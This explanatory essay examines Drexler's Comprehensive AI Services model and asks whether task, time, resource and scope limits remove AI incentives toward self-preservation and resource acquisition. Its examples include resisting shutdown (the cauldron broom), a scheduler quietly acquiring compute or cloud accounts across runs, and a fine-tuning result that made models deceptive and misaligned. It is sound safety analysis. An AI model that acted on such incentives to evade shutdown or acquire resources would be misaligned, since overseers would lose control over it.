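# Which limits make AI services safe: task, time, resources and scope

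## AI services, their four limits and the safety argument

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how highly capable AI could arrive and how people could use it without losing control of it. K. Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was responding to writers who pictured advanced AI as a single powerful machine with goals of its own and asked how to give it good ones. Drexler thinks nobody needs to build that machine, because a large set of separate systems, each doing a job that someone has asked for, could do whatever people would want from it, from translating books to designing spacecraft. Some of these systems would develop new ones, so the set could grow to cover any task, which is why the services are called comprehensive.

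The safety of the scheme depends heavily on limits. Each system gets a definite task, a time limit and a resource limit. Drexler argues that a system with such limits need not develop the dangerous subgoals that other writers expect of a powerful AI. He lists many control measures but declines to call any one of them necessary or sufficient, so readers must work out what each limit contributes.

### Services and agents

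Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. An autonomous machine that serves no outside client's purposes is not providing a service, however clever it is. When he discusses safety, he describes services more narrowly, as typically delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI safety, similarly defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

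Drexler contrasts AI services with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a unified system that pursues open-ended goals over an indefinite future. He describes the agent as able to improve its own abilities through internal machinery, with workings that outsiders cannot easily see and goals that concern the state of the world. With services, developers and their tools make the improvements, and the released products can stay fixed. He admits that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, so it is useful to know what makes a system more like one or the other.

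Drexler's model case is language translation. The system takes in a string of text, puts out another, and then does the same for the next request. Drexler calls the task episodic, meaning that each request is a self-contained run. He points out that translating a chemistry textbook well requires knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel well requires psychology and history, so the ideal translator would have nearly complete knowledge of the world. Google's neural translation system, trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, has no goal beyond translating the sentence in front of it, and Drexler holds that the goal would stay that small however much intelligence was applied to it. The task stays limited even as the system's knowledge grows freely. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

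Translation is an easy case, because a translator barely acts on the world. Drexler says that theorem provers and design optimisers are not agents in any conventional sense, but he wants his safety argument to cover services that are agents too. In his London talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he counted self-driving cars as agents, since they plan and make decisions on the road, and also as services. He took the same view of AI systems that would plan and execute military tactics, saying that many would be agents with bounded tasks and bounded goals. When a service is an agent, its safety has to come from these bounds.

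### Convergent instrumental goals

The standard illustration of the danger that the bounds are supposed to remove is a chess-playing robot described by Omohundro (2008). He argued that, if built without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. None of this is part of the robot's goal. But as Omohundro (2016) pointed out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, a robot that is turned off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), it would also have a use for more computing power, and for money to spend on chess books and tutors.

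The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because those help with almost anything. Such subgoals are the convergent instrumental goals. Drexler works from Bostrom's list of five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue a long-term goal.
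- Goal-content integrity: an agent whose goal has changed will stop working towards the old one.
- Cognitive enhancement: a more intelligent agent can do more.
- Technological perfection: better technology extends what the agent can do.
- Resource acquisition: so does control of more money, matter, energy or computation.

These subgoals put a system in conflict with people, who can switch it off or edit its goal, and who own most of the resources it could use. This would hardly matter in a weak chess program, but a system that could out-plan its owners might prevent them from correcting it, which would make a small mistake in the original goal permanent. Choosing a harmless-sounding goal does not protect against this, since the subgoals follow from playing chess about as readily as from conquest.

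Philosophers still argue over how much of Bostrom's list is right. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are drawn at random and used decision theory to work out which choices rationality would then favour. Gallow found biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving the agent's present desires. The second supports an item on the list. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would produce the subgoals on the list, but denies that this range includes the goals of AI services.

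### The four limits, inside and outside the objective

Suppose a factory uses a service to schedule one day's deliveries. The service has one hour and 50 dollars of computation. It can read the factory's order book and write one file, the schedule.

This arrangement contains four limits. A task limit specifies one result, and nothing beyond it counts as success. A time limit ends the work after a set period or excludes later events from the objective. A resource limit puts a cap or a price on the computation, money, memory or tools the system may use. A scope limit restricts what the system can read, reach or change.

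Drexler mostly uses "scope" to mean how much of the world a goal is about, which belongs under the task limit. A goal of narrow scope concerns something like one sentence or one day's deliveries, while one of indefinite scope might concern the whole economy. He sometimes uses the word to mean access, as the fourth limit does. For example, he says that conventional software objectives have bounds on their "scope of action", and describes a cancer research system that experiments in particular laboratories. He wrote the text as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, and he apologises in the preface for making only a modest effort to harmonise the terms.

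Each of the four limits can be internal or external. An internal limit is part of what developers optimise the system for, so the system gains nothing by exceeding it. An external limit is enforced from outside the system, and it holds whatever the system's objective is, as long as the enforcement works.

| Limit | In the delivery service | Internal form | External form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One day's schedule | Only the quality of that schedule adds to the score | The factory's software accepts one schedule and discards any other output |
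| Time | One hour | The score is final when the hour ends | The operator stops the process after sixty minutes |
| Resources | 50 dollars of computation | Every dollar spent lowers the score | The billing account refuses charges above 50 dollars |
| Scope | Read the order book, write one file | Any effect beyond the file lowers the score | File permissions block all other access |

Drexler discusses both forms without giving them these names. His section 8 covers objectives that penalize a system for using resources or causing side effects. His section 9 covers controls at a system's boundaries. Developers can prevent a system from performing a task by withholding information the task requires. They can also reset the system between runs so that nothing accumulates. He favors these boundary controls because they can work even when nobody understands the system's internal representations,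 which he expects to stay opaque.

The two forms of limit fail in different ways. An internal limit depends on training. Developers may include a penalty for computation in the score and still end up with a system that does not behave as though computation were penalized. File permissions and billing caps depend on sound enforcement instead, and they can prevent the system from getting a better score. Suppose a scheduler is scored only on schedule quality, and its billing account cuts it off at 50 dollars. If more computation would improve the schedule, getting around the cap would raise the system's score. A large enough penalty for computation in the score would remove that benefit.

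A single limit can hold in one form and fail in another. The factory's trucks leave the next morning. If the manager scores the service on how those deliveries go, its objective extends about a day past the hour, even though the operator still stops the process on time. A "one-hour limit" on an AI system is therefore ambiguous, because it can refer to how long the system runs or to how far ahead its objective extends.

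### The argument as four premises

Drexler's case is spread over several short sections, mostly in section 19, and he never lays it out as a proof. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Intelligence of any level can serve more or less any goal, including the goal of completing a small task (section 19.2). This premise uses none of the limits.
2. Convergent instrumental goals arise only from goals "of indefinite scope and duration" (section 19.1). With "scope" in Drexler's usual sense, this one relies on the task limit and the time limit.
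3. Practical tasks are bounded in scope and duration, or people can make them so (section 19.6). The limits are again those on task and time.
4. For a bounded task, pursuing the dangerous subgoals would waste resources, and optimisation removes the waste (sections 19.4 and 8.4). Here the resource limit comes in, in its internal form, on top of the limits on task and time.

From these he concludes that even systems of superhuman ability could perform practical tasks without acquiring the dangerous subgoals. He writes that such systems "need not" be agents with open-ended goals. This is a claim about what developers can build, and it does not guarantee that every system with a deadline and a budget will avoid those subgoals. It also concerns services individually, which leaves open how they would behave in combination.

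None of the four premises includes a scope limit, meaning a limit on what a system can read, reach or change. Drexler includes access restrictions among his control measures, but his core argument would still hold for a system with unrestricted internet access, provided that its task and time were bounded and its objective penalized resource use. This is a bold position, since many engineers asked to make the delivery service safe would probably start with its file permissions.

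The first premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with any goal. Bostrom used it to warn that great intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Drexler uses it to argue that intelligence can go with a very small goal. He also argues that a perfectly rational system need not care about the world at large. People who think it must sometimes cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. Drexler replies in section 6.4 that the theorem hardly restricts what the function is about. An agent that does nothing satisfies the conditions, and so does an agent that acts only once, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with another.

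A perfectly rational delivery service could therefore have a very modest utility function. One way to write down the sort of objective that Drexler describes in section 8 is

U = q − λc − μs

where q is the quality of the schedule, c is the cost of the resources used, s measures side effects outside the task, and λ and μ are weights that the developers choose. In section 8.5 he notes that the weight on computation need not match its market price. Developers can set it higher, simply to shape the system.

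The second premise is the least secure. Bostrom's condition, as Drexler quotes it, is that the agent's final goals "concern the future", and a goal about tomorrow's deliveries meets it. The much stronger phrase about indefinite scope and duration is Drexler's own, and Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot does not depend on it. If someone shuts the scheduler down at minute thirty, no file appears, so staying on until the file exists helps the scheduler just as staying on helps the robot. The time limit removes any reason to stay on after the hour, but not the reason to stay on during it. In section 19.4, Drexler more carefully says that "longer-term" subgoals offer no net benefit, and this weaker version of the premise is easier to defend.

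Drexler also gives what looks like a counterexample. In section 19.3 he recalls a remark that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, made in conversation around 1990. Minsky observed that a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The goal is narrow, but it produces a subgoal of enormous scope. Drexler uses the example to explain why instrumental convergence is a real phenomenon. He does not return to it in the following pages, where he argues that bounded tasks escape instrumental convergence.

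He could answer that the chess goal is narrow in subject but unbounded in every other way. "The best possible game" sets no standard of play that would be good enough, no deadline and no charge for materials. In the formula above, λ and μ are both zero, so any gain in q, however small, justifies any expense and any side effect. The delivery service would be in the same position if the manager removed the limits of an hour and 50 dollars and asked for the best possible schedule, even though the job would still be one day's deliveries for one factory. So a task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Minsky's example is compatible with premise 2 only if "indefinite scope" covers goals like this one, and in that case much depends on how a client words the request.

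*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, disputes that a chess program could have such a subgoal. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined. A chess program searches over moves, and buying hardware is not a move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This is surely right about ordinary chess programs, and it would be right about a scheduler that searches only over ways to assign orders to trucks. Such a search space is a very strong internal limit. But the post also raises the obvious reply, which concerns algorithms with a wider search space. The systems that worried Omohundro and Minsky search over plans of action in the world, which can include buying hardware. Some of Drexler's own services, such as those that plan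 military operations, would have to search over such plans too.

The third premise is partly descriptive and partly practical. Drexler observes that clients want their tasks finished without undue cost or delay, and that the same is true of the work behind a service: consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, and producing upgrades. Developing a scheduler is a different task from scheduling, and it too comes to an end. Where a task has no natural end, people can often give it one. The factory needs deliveries every day for years, but its staff can request them one day at a time.

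Not everyone will want to limit AI systems to bounded tasks. Drexler himself says that people may well give a highly adaptive system the open-ended goal of maximising money, and that this "presents particularly difficult problems". He also warns of enormous risks from autonomous corporations in unconstrained pursuit of profit. The premise that tasks will be bounded is therefore plausible as a statement about what practical work requires, but weaker as a forecast of what people will ask for. His safety argument applies only to those who keep to bounded tasks.

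The fourth premise combines two claims that are easy to confuse. One concerns a system in the middle of its work. Suppose the delivery service could rent an extra machine, and the better schedule would be worth an extra 5 dollars to the factory. If λ is set so that a dollar of cost cancels a dollar of quality, a system optimised for this score would rent the machine for 2 dollars but not for 20. So whether such subgoals bring "no net benefit" depends on prices. The claim is very plausible for the grand subgoals on Bostrom's list. Seizing a data centre, for example, would cost a great deal, and most of the benefit would arrive after the hour had ended, when it no longer counts. But the claim can be false for small acquisitions within the hour.

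Drexler also expects that developers who train a system for efficiency will remove its capacity for irrelevant planning, much as engineers who optimise a racing car end up with a vehicle that cannot carry a busload of passengers. On this account, the finished scheduler does not generate plans to seize a data centre, even to reject them, because such planning used computation in training and brought no reward. In section 8.4 he adds that when the objective is merely bounded, distant effects contribute no value, so the system does not aim at them, but it does not avoid them either. Stronger optimisation actively reduces resource use and side effects only when the objective also penalises them. In the formula, λ and μ are zero in the first case and nonzero in the second.

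Training of this kind can remove only behavior that lowers the score. If irrelevant planning costs a thousandth of a cent on a run that earns several dollars, training discourages it only slightly. If a habit of acquiring extra resources improved schedules during training by enough to outweigh the developers' penalty for it, training would strengthen the habit.

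## Fixed tasks

A task limit is meant to give a system a point at which it has finished. A system that scores one point per paperclip never finishes, because another paperclip always raises its score, and so does anything that helps to make one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) traces many worries about human extinction to goals like this, under which every extra unit of time, energy or material can yield an extra unit of value. A client who needs a hundred paperclips can instead ask for exactly a hundred, so that the system scores 1 if they exist and 0 if they do not. Further paperclips add nothing to the score, so once the system has made a hundred, it seems to have no use for more wire, machines or time.

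The delivery service would have a fixed task of this kind if it scored 1 for a schedule that delivered every order on the right day, and 0 for any other. That would be enough for most factories, but a system can almost never be certain that it has succeeded.

### The paperclip order and the cauldron

Bostrom raised this difficulty in chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips, and argues that it would not stop there. The philosopher John Danaher quotes the main passage in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. The AI can count its paperclips only through its senses and memory, and a sensible reasoner allows some small probability that these are wrong. It can reduce the chance that it has fallen short by making more. Bostrom adds that it might build a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has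 failed in some obscure way. In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the order is for ten paperclips and the AI still never stops, so reducing the order doesn't make it safer.

The best-known illustration comes from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk Soares gave at Google as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It adapts a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a program that gives the broom a score for a full cauldron and nothing for extra buckets. But if the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, since the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. The broom therefore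 follows its program by continuing to pour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked through the same case more exactly in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. His broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron and ends at a fixed hour, and a few buckets of water are enough for the top score. The broom still floods the workshop, because it maximises its expected score, which here equals the probability of success. That probability never reaches exactly 1, since a camera could be faulty or a memory corrupted. Under what statisticians call Cromwell's rule, nobody should give a factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. So there is always another plan that takes a little more effort and is a little more likely to succeed.

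Asking Minsky's chess machine for something more modest than the best possible game would not necessarily make it safe. The broom's task is modest, but it still seeks more water and more time. Its score has a maximum, but no plan is certain to reach it, so more water and time can still improve the broom's chances.

This argument assumes a system that chooses among plans of action to maximise its expected score. Many services don't work this way. A translator that returns one string of text, for example, has no further action to take. Services that act in the world over many steps are closer to the system the argument assumes, so the limits matter most for them.

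### A price on effort

The broom keeps working because effort costs it nothing. Suppose that success is worth 1, that p is the probability of success as things stand, and that some further action would raise it to p′ at a cost of c dollars. If the objective charges λ for each dollar, the system takes the action when

p′ − p > λc

In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky points out that an AI whose task is to paint one car pink will rank a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, a gain of 0.0009. If λ, the weight on cost, is zero, the system always acts, whether the improvement costs 20 dollars or 20 million. With a weight of 0.0001 per dollar, a 20-dollar action incurs a penalty of 0.002, more than twice the gain, so the system drops it. It would still take a 5-dollar action that brought the same improvement, because the penalty would be only 0.0005.

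The same weight gives a highest acceptable price for every other step towards certainty:

| Probability of success rises from | to | Gain | Most the system would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $9,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | $900 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | $90 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | $9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | $0.90 |

Each further nine in the probability of success is worth a tenth as much as the last. Once the probability reaches 0.999, raising it to 1 is worth only 10 dollars, which rules out building Bostrom's huge computer. No plan that costs more than 10,000 dollars can score better than doing nothing, since success adds at most 1 to the score. The weight on spending therefore acts as a spending limit within the objective, unlike a hard cap, which is imposed from outside. A client can set the weight according to what the job is worth. If the factory would never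 pay more than 50 dollars for a schedule, the weight should be 0.02 per dollar, and the step from 0.999 to 0.9999 is then worth four and a half cents.

Drexler's objectives in sections 8.1 and 8.4 are bounded and also penalise resource use and side effects. He observes in section 8.2 that worries about powerful optimisation usually involve open-ended objectives and weak resource constraints. Soares's broom has a fixed task but no resource constraint, so it meets only half of Drexler's conditions. The cauldron example shows that a task limit alone is insufficient, but it does not show that a task limit combined with such penalties would fail.

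One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that could never stop optimising. This is a fair point about what people will buy, but the bill affects the broom's choices only if the broom's score includes it. Otherwise the owner has to notice the bill and cut the power, and a broom that maximises the chance of a full cauldron has a reason to prevent that.

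A penalty on effort may not stop the broom from flooding the workshop, because water is cheap. If a bucket costs one cent, a weight of 0.0001 per dollar subtracts only one millionth of a point from the broom's score, and the broom will pour whenever another bucket raises the probability of success by more than that. The cost of the water does not include the damage to Mickey's workshop. Soares likewise criticizes the original program for leaving out everything else that Mickey cared about. So the objective also needs a penalty for side effects, which was the term μs in the formula for the delivery service.

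On this point, Drexler refers readers to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017). Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI whose objective keeps its overall effect on the world small could safely pursue many goals that would otherwise be unsafe, without anyone having to list every possible harm. They see two challenges for designers, defining low impact and still allowing enough impact for the AI to be useful. They are fairly hopeful about the second, because people can usually describe the good effect they want much more clearly than all the bad effects they fear, so designers can make a specific exception for the good effect.

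The other gap is in the top row of the table. A price discourages spending on the last fraction of certainty, but it does much less to discourage spending on success itself. If someone switches the broom off before it has fetched any water, it fails, just as the scheduler does if it is stopped at minute thirty. Staying on is therefore worth almost the whole point, and at this weight the broom would spend up to nearly 10,000 dollars on it. It would readily resist being switched off if that cost only a few cents. This incentive is strong until the job is done and then disappears almost entirely, which is a benefit of a fixed task.

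Soares explains why adding an off switch to the objective does not easily fix this. If the designers reward the broom for being suspended whenever someone has pressed the button, the broom gains by influencing whether anyone presses it, in whichever direction scores better. If they instead adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed, Soares says the objective is equivalent to one in which the probability of a press is zero. The broom would leave the button alone, but it would also accept a software update that deleted the button as dead code. In 2017 he knew of no method that avoided both problems and also gave the system a reason to keep the button working.

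### Task-directed AGI

Yudkowsky's own proposal is a task-directed AGI, an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals that a user gives it. His definition of a task, in Arbital, requires that a system can satisfy the goal as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. The effort condition serves the same purpose as Drexler's charge for resources. Filling the cauldron with the greatest possible certainty fails this condition, so it is not a task in Yudkowsky's sense, however small the cauldron.

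Yudkowsky's remedy for the broom is to let it carry out any plan whose expected score is at least 0.95. The broom finds a plan that is reasonably sure to fill the cauldron, carries it out and stops, because extra effort would not satisfy the rule any better. He thinks this does count as a task. But he points out that the rule permits excess. Flooding the workshop also gives a score above 0.95, and under the rule that plan is no worse than a few careful buckets. In Arbital's entry on mild optimisation, he adds that a system able to modify itself could satisfy the rule by turning itself into a maximiser. Bostrom has a similar doubt, according to Danaher, because nothing guarantees that the AI would reach 95 percent by a method people would find sensible.

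A penalty is better than a threshold in this respect, since any penalty on effort and damage makes a few buckets score higher than a flood. But the system still searches as hard as it can for the plan with the highest score after penalties, and if the designers forgot to penalise something, a thorough search is likely to find the omission. Yudkowsky makes this argument about measures of low impact. A system that tries to reduce its impact to the twentieth decimal place will put great pressure on any subtle flaw in the measure. He would rather have a system that gets the impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it.

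Yudkowsky calls this mild optimisation, and nobody had a satisfactory version of it when he wrote. Taylor et al. (2016) list how to build systems that stop once they have achieved the goal pretty well as an open research problem. Jessica Taylor suggests the quantilizer, which roughly picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of possible outcomes, measured against what would happen if it did nothing. Because it never aims for the single best outcome, rewriting itself as a maximiser is not an equally acceptable option. Yudkowsky regards this as progress but not quite what is needed, since a quantilizer might deliberately fall short where good long-run outcomes are very unlikely by default.

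Yudkowsky and Drexler agree that a small goal is not enough and that the system also needs a reason to stop trying. They disagree about what else is needed to make it safe. A task-directed AGI can be a single general system that takes one order after another, so Yudkowsky also wants low impact and mild optimisation. He wants every process inside the system to have a bounded job, too. A system with a sensible overall goal might contain a routine that improves its use of memory as far as possible, with no natural end. Soares warns that if developers cannot tell whether such routines exist, the safety of the overall goal may not matter. Drexler would divide the work among many systems, and he expects optimisation to remove most of the unwanted activity inside each one.

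### Whether optimisation narrows a system

That expectation is separate from the claim about stopping. A service that has finished its task has no reason to do more, and Drexler holds that it will also have lost the ability to do much else. He means his comparison with the racing car and the bus, in section 8.3, quite literally. He says that off-task abilities use resources, so optimisation that takes those resources into account will exclude them. An efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". In section 9.3 he says that abilities far from a system's task will be "reliably absent".

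If this is right, a task limit protects people both because the delivery service would gain nothing by seizing a data centre and because it would not know how to. Section 8.5 extends the point to dangers that nobody has foreseen. A badly worded goal can lead a capable planner to a perverse plan with surprising side effects, but a system without off-task knowledge and off-task planning has much less to make such plans from. In section 9.5, Drexler also suggests training a system with access to an efficient outside tool, so that it does not develop an equivalent ability of its own and people can see when it uses the tool.

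Most systems that companies now use for narrow jobs are built on a large language model that developers have trained on an enormous range of text. A client adapts the model to a job with written instructions or with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that job. The model that translates a contract can also write software, answer medical questions and plan a delivery route, so Drexler's sentence about the translator and the vehicle path is false of these systems.

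His own example shows why. The seats of a bus are useless on a race track, so a racing team loses nothing by removing them. Abilities in language are much harder to separate. Drexler's ideal translator knows nearly everything about the world, and much of what a system needs to translate a novel about a lorry driver is also useful for planning a lorry's route. Developers could not remove the ability to plan routes without some risk to the ability to translate. Yudkowsky anticipated this in Arbital's *Limited AGI*, where he wrote that a general AI has no handmade module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so designers cannot simply build the two at different levels of ability.

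Development costs can also favour a general system. Drexler counts the resources an unneeded ability uses when a system runs, but not the cost of development. A separate translator, scheduler and programmer might cost far more to build than one model that does all three jobs. A developer who minimises total cost could then choose the general model, even if it wastes some computation on every sentence. So optimisation that penalises the use of every resource, as Drexler describes, can still leave many off-task abilities in place.

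His point about withheld information, in section 9.3, has the same weakness. He is surely right that a system cannot infer a Wikipedia article from physics data that contain no language, but a model already trained on Wikipedia contains that information before the client chooses a task. A client who wants a scheduler with information only about orders and trucks would have to start from a different model.

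### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training sometimes changes how a model behaves outside its task, so its off-task abilities may not be harmless. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that developers had trained to be helpful and harmless, and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to behave in toxic and otherwise harmful ways on general questions. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

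They also ran two comparisons. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not produce it either. It seems to have mattered that the model was trained to write bad code for a user who had no reason to want it, which can't be seen from the code alone.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code became more misaligned on all six tests. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, and 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment test. The researchers suggest that handing over insecure code without saying so may be closer to deception than to general misbehavior, which would explain the order of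 the results.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. It compares three versions of each model, one from before the fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on insecure code and one fine-tuned with the same recipe on secure code. The researchers asked every version the eight open-ended questions from the original experiment, thirty times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers for alignment. Scores fell after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four model families.

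The effect is not universal, though. Earlier researchers found none in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* covers open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and reports that size and initial alignment predict how susceptible a model is. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), but the researchers caution that this may only show that such models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies widely between questions.

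Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity on prompts like those in the training data and on the unrelated test questions. The two shifts overlapped to a moderate or high degree. This fits the idea that abilities are entangled, so that training on one kind of prompt changes parts of the network that also handle others. The researchers also tried various learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well while keeping better general behavior, but did not find a convincing one.

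Drexler's claim in section 8.3 is conditional on the objective penalizing resource use and off-task effects, and the fine-tuning in these experiments did not test that condition. Much of it used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. Nothing in that method would remove an ability to answer general questions. A developer who shrank the model as far as the task allowed, and penalized bad answers on other subjects, might get something nearer to Drexler's racing car. The experiments therefore refute the simpler belief that training a capable model on a narrow task gives it narrow behavior, but they do not refute the claim as Drexler wrote it.

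The secure-code comparison also suggests that a factory that fine-tunes a model on good schedules has little reason to expect hostile answers about other subjects. It would have more reason to worry if the example schedules quietly broke the law on drivers' hours. The experiments did not test this, but such schedules resemble insecure code because they look like ordinary work and harm the person who relies on them. Even then, the experiments tested only what models say, and a model that gives toxic advice need not have any plan to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, which are among the subgoals on Bostrom's list.

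In 2023 Drexler revisited his report in light of language models. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology now provided translation, summaries, medical answers, code and much else. He did not think this undermined the services model, arguing that general capabilities can support focused roles and that a general system is easier to specialise. Developers and clients specialise these systems through further training and through instructions that set the context, and they get better performance, lower costs and more reliable behavior. He described the resulting focus on tasks as flawed but bounded.

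This is a good defense of the idea that AI can work as services, but it gives up most of the claim about lost abilities. A system plays a role because it has been told or trained to, and it can stop playing it. Drexler observed in the same review that language models will readily play an AI with bounded goals or one that proposes plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. A factory that uses a general model as its scheduler gets a system that may be able to rent machines, write software and persuade a supplier to extend credit. An objective that penalizes effort and side effects can still make most of those actions not worth taking, but the factory can no longer count on the scheduler being unable to take them.

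## Limits on time

A time limit should remove the benefit of self-preservation and resource acquisition, because both take effort now and help only later. For example, a scheduler that can rent machines or persuade a supplier to extend credit may have no use for either if it has only an hour. Whether the limit works depends on what stops when the hour ends.

A time limit can restrict how long a system runs, how far into the future its objective extends, or what one run passes on to the next. A system can meet any one of these limits without meeting the other two.

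### Run length, horizon and carry-over

Run length is the time between starting the system and stopping it. The horizon is the latest moment at which events can still change the score. Carry-over is whatever one run leaves behind for later runs to use, such as a file of notes. An episode in the strict sense limits all three, because the run ends, the score is final and the operator resets the system. A factory could easily set up its scheduler with only one of the limits:

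| Arrangement | Run length | Horizon | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stops each run after an hour, but the score is the month's delivery costs | One hour | One month | Notes file |
| The scheduler never stops, but each schedule gets a final score as soon as it appears | All year | One schedule | Notes file |
| The scheduler works all year to maximise the year's profit, and then the operator erases everything | All year | One year | None |

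In the top row, many short runs can add up to one long project. The monthly score gives every run a reason to help the later ones. For example, one run could spend its hour opening an account with a cloud provider and leave the password in the notes for the next run to use.

The scheduler in the middle row has little reason to prepare for next week, because its score never depends on anything after the current schedule. This is true even though it never stops or loses its memory, which makes it sound more worrying than the system in the top row. The system in the bottom row is the most dangerous of the three, because a year is long enough to pursue most of the goals on Bostrom's list, and erasing its memory afterwards would not prevent that.

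A service's horizon can also be much longer than its run when its product is a plan. A planning service might work for ten minutes and write a ten-year strategy. If the client scores the strategy on how well it would work, the service has a horizon of ten years. Even if the service isn't trying to acquire anything itself, its strategy could include buying up competitors and deceiving the regulator. The ten-minute limit doesn't prevent this, so somebody has to read the plan before anyone carries it out.

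Carry-over is probably the easiest of the three to overlook. Clearing the scheduler's memory doesn't cancel the machines it has rented or take back the messages it has sent. Developers may also train the next version of the model on records of earlier runs, and then those runs affect later ones through the model. A reset separates one run from another only if it deals with all of these effects.

### When a detour pays

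Even if the factory gets all three limits right, the scheduler still has its hour. Suppose it improves the schedule at a steady rate by comparing one arrangement after another, and its score rises with the amount of work it does. It could also take a detour, stopping for c minutes to get more computing power and then working g times as fast. If T minutes are left, working straight through gives T minutes' worth of work, and taking the detour gives g(T − c). The detour pays only if

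g(T − c) > T, or T > gc/(g − 1)

If a scheduler can double its working rate by taking a ten-minute detour, a deadline removes the incentive to do so only in the last 20 minutes. With an hour left, the scheduler would get 100 minutes' worth of work done by taking the detour, against 60 without it. With 15 minutes left, it would get only 10 minutes' worth done by taking the detour, so it should carry on as it is.

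The threshold falls if the system gets faster:

| Working rate after the detour | Time left needed for a 10-minute detour | Time left needed for a 1-minute detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 110 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1.5 times | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 times | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10 times | 11.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

A system that can arrange the same doubling in one minute needs only two minutes to make up the time. Small gains also become worthwhile. The slow scheduler would never spend ten minutes of its hour on a 10 percent improvement, since it would need 110 minutes to make up the time, but the fast one would need only 11. So a fixed time limit protects less as systems speed up. To get the same protection from a system ten times as fast, the operator would have to cut the hour to six minutes.

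This assumes that the detour speeds up along with everything else, which isn't always true. Faster thinking does not make concrete set sooner or a lorry full of processors arrive earlier. A one-hour limit will still rule out any plan that depends on building something physical or waiting for a bank to open. As AI gets faster, the limit will give less protection against steps done entirely in software, such as renting cloud machines or copying a program.

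A task limit also helps here. If the scheduler needs only a fixed amount of work to reach the top score, and will finish in time anyway, working faster doesn't raise its score. If the factory also rewards it for finishing early, it again has an incentive to speed up. The detour lets it finish sooner whenever the remaining work, in minutes at its present rate, exceeds gc/(g − 1), the same threshold as before.

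The calculation also shows why "a one-day task" is ambiguous. People often describe a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it. A system that works a hundred times as fast as a person would finish an eight-hour job in about five minutes. If the client lets it run for eight hours, it has time for a hundred working days of human labour.

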